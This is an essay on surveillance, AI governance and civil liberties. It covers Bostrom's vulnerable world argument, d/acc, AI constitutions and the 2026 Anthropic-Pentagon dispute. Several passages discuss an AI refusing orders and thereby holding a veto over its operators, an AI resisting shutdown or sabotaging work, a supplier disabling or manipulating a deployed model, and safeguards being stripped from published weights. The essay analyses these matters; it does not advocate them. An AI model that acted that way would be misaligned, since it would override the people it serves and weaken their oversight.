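The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. His argument for surveillance runs roughly like this:

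1. A future technology may let one person or a small group cause mass destruction with materials that are available everywhere.
2. Plausibly, more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment.
3. Governments might be unable to keep the method secret or remove the materials.
4. They would then have to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation.
5. (Conclusion) The likelier such a technology is, the stronger the reason to build universal surveillance.

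In Nick Bostrom's illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world, at $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 is a price he thinks the technology might reach, not an estimate of its current cost. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be $1.08 trillion, about 0.8% of world output adjusted for price differences between countries, but 1.2% at market exchange rates. He thinks savings on police, courts and prisons could outweigh the cost.

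The number of mistakes could be much higher. Bostrom writes that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean imprisoning 770,000 innocent people along with 7,700 plotters.

Bostrom raises the objection that the tags would make dissidents as easy to find as bomb-makers. He says surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end if a harmful ideology captured a world government. He presents his argument as one consideration among several, as a critical forum essay, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, acknowledges.

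Some of Bostrom's scenarios call for strong global governance, but Caplan thought a single world government would make lasting totalitarianism much more likely. A civilisation that lost 15% of its people could rebuild, whereas people might never escape totalitarian lock-in. If Caplan was right, a world government would have to prevent a great deal of devastation to be worth the risk.

Another forum essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, disputes the premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development won't necessarily continue. Having few such people would make devastation less likely, but that is little comfort if a weapon is so powerful that one person could cause it.

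Defenders of monitoring reply that good design could prevent abuse. In Bostrom's version, software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them, while AI and human overseers watch the officers doing the monitoring. A stricter design would report only whether a particular danger was present. For example, an airport sniffer dog can detect explosives in a suitcase without anyone reading the letters inside.

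A government that controlled the software in wearable surveillance tags could reprogram them to listen for plans to strike. Pettit would want somebody outside the government to control such changes. That might work in a country with independent courts, but the judges would also wear tags, which the government could use to monitor them.

Narrower monitoring avoids much of this problem. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in some biology laboratories and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These measures would leave nearly everyone unwatched. They wouldn't stop an attack that needed only household materials, but nobody has shown that such an attack is possible.

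### Central or wide access to advanced AI

Some people would restrict advanced AI in the same way, by allowing only a few monitored developers to build it. A government can inspect five companies more thoroughly than 5,000, and fewer developers means fewer chances for one of them to release a dangerous agent. But those few would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe as one route to a coup.

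Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, preferably ones that don't depend on a central authority. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software, and cryptography that lets people prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. Buterin thinks people stay free more easily where defence is easy, as it was in the Swiss mountains, because they don't need a powerful protector.

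This is the most attractive answer to Bostrom because it challenges his fourth premise. If air filtration stopped an engineered virus from spreading, governments would have less reason to watch everyone who might make one. Small companies and poor countries could also use widely available AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Wide access has its own dangers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough computing power can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Defences may also fall behind attacks, and some attacks, such as one with Szilard's imaginary bomb, may have no affordable defence.

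In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin accepted that defence might not be enough. As a last resort, he suggested building AI chips that stop working unless several international bodies sign an approval every week. One approval would cover every chip, so the bodies could pause all of them but couldn't single out a rival's, which removes much of the temptation to abuse the power. However, anyone who had secretly made chips that don't need approval would gain an enormous advantage during a pause.

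Developers can give defenders early access to new models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Early access gives defenders time to repair their systems, but it lets a private company decide who counts as a defender.

### Obedience and refusal

The obedient AI tax inspectors that Barak describes would pursue a government's opponents without protest. AI that sometimes refuses orders could protect people from such a government, but refusing would also give power to the AI, or to whoever wrote its rules.

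Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past tyrants needed. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power was gained fairly, whether courts or elections can check it, and whether its holders act openly. But Claude may only decline, as a conscientious objector would, and must not lie, sabotage work or resist being shut down.

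The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the businesses that use its models, then those of users. It prohibits using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life. These are largely commitments about what OpenAI will allow, whereas Anthropic explicitly asks its model to judge Anthropic too.

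Each company wrote its own rules and can change them. Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones, and a government that wanted obedient AI would probably ask for a specialised model.

Restricting an AI system to open refusal is a sensible compromise, because people can still replace it. But if a ministry gives 1,000 clerks an unjust order, some will refuse and others will obey, and the government will learn something from the number who refuse. A thousand copies of one model would probably all do the same thing, which would give the model a veto over the ministry if they refused and leave no check at all if they obeyed. Using models from several developers would reduce both risks.

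### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a 2026 dispute over whether the developer itself may refuse. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Defense Department used Claude, and couldn't change or shut down a model once the department had it.

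In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

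In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the department use the company's AI for mass domestic surveillance. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

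Hegseth answered that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His under secretary Emil Michael wrote that a hostile supplier might disable or alter its model during a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

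This argument has some merit, since nobody elected Anthropic. But a supplier's refusal to do one kind of work is much weaker than a veto if the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised these concerns. One company's refusal therefore does little to protect the public unless its rivals also refuse or its model is much better than theirs.

The government did much more than change suppliers. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, though she left the department free to choose its suppliers. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining reason was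 that it didn't trust the company. Lin also noted that the day after the designation, Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" about a contract.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority worried that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, one of the two judges in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

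Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

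Each side accused the other of wanting power that nobody could check. Neither ruling decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The department asked only for lawful uses, so the public's protection depends on what the law forbids.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has the most explicit list of bans. The bans most relevant to surveillance have applied since February 2025.

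| Banned use of AI | Main exceptions |
|---|---|
| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling alone | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |
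| Scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer someone's politics, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, and some police uses |
| Scoring people's social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified or unrelated penalties | None |

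Police who want to use live recognition need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. These conditions protect people from domination because someone outside the police can refuse permission.

The Act has large gaps, however. It doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't have settled a European version of Anthropic's dispute. It also doesn't ban searching recorded footage for a face, but classes this as a high-risk use with its own conditions, which don't apply yet.

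There is little evidence so far on whether the bans work, and an older case suggests they may be hard to enforce. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet. Several European regulators fined it under data protection law, with the Dutch regulator imposing a fine of €30.5 million in 2024, but the company denied that European rules applied to it.

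### Warrants and purchased data

A warrant also protects non-domination, because an official has to persuade a judge before searching. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past location records from a phone company. Federal agencies have still bought similar data from brokers without one. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this in 2024, but the Senate didn't pass it. Montana restricted such purchases by its own officials in 2025. Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's commercial language models could be used against Americans.

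Even modest obstacles can reduce searches. Under Section 702, a surveillance law, American agencies have collected foreigners' messages without a warrant, including their messages with Americans. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI began requiring its staff to opt in before searching this collection and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. According to official statistics, its searches for Americans fell from nearly three million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 two years later. The new rules had less effect than this fall suggests, because one cyberattack investigation accounted for more than half of the earlier searches.

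In her companion article, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), Patel argues that using language models for this work erodes the rules that protect Americans. For example, an officer who asks a model to summarise the whole collection might learn about an American without searching for that person's name.

Warrants avoid the conflict between safety and freedom when police already have a suspect. They don't fully answer Bostrom's concern about an attacker who might arouse no suspicion until it was too late.

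### Separate databases

Keeping records in separate databases also protects people from domination, because no single office can assemble a full record of everyone's life. The US Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies share personal records, though with broad exceptions for "routine use" and law enforcement. A 1988 amendment generally requires an agency to verify a computer match, notify the person and let her contest it before cutting her benefits, requirements that Australia's Robodebt scheme would have had trouble meeting.

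The legal separation of government records depends on the government's willingness to keep it. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records. Germany's Constitutional Court, by contrast, ruled in 2023 that laws in Hesse and Hamburg gave the police too much freedom to analyse combined databases. Hesse, which was using Palantir's software, had to tighten its law. The ruling is evidence that an independent court can limit such systems, though it doesn't show how much abuse it prevented.

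### Explanations and human appeals

A right to contest automated decisions protects self-government and shields people from wrongful penalties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, people can ask for a human to intervene and challenge the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so a company can't always avoid the rule by having an employee sign the decision letter. Once the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, people will also be able to ask what part such a system played in certain decisions about them.

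In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Robodebt's victims won appeals for years while the scheme continued. An appeal would protect many more people if a successful one forced the agency to recheck every case decided by the same method.

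### Alternatives to one app or one company

Non-digital alternatives make it easier to refuse a technology, so they protect people from depending on whoever controls it. The EU's 2024 regulation on digital identity wallets makes their use voluntary and forbids disadvantaging people without one in access to services or work. Norway strengthened shoppers' right to pay with cash in the same year. Neither law has been in force long enough for its effects to be clear. A legal right to an alternative may also become worthless if too few people use the alternative to sustain it, so governments may have to require a minimum level of service as well as protect the right to refuse.

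Competition and portability rules protect people from domination by one company. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let users move their data elsewhere free of charge. The best evidence for such rules comes from telephones. Brian Viard (2007) found that AT&T cut its margins on toll-free services after American businesses gained the right in 1993 to keep their toll-free numbers when changing provider. Moving a phone number is much easier than replacing a hospital's AI system, because the new system might have to learn years of local practice.

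These rules could also make a state less dependent on one AI supplier, but they do nothing to slow automation, and the extra competition may speed it up.
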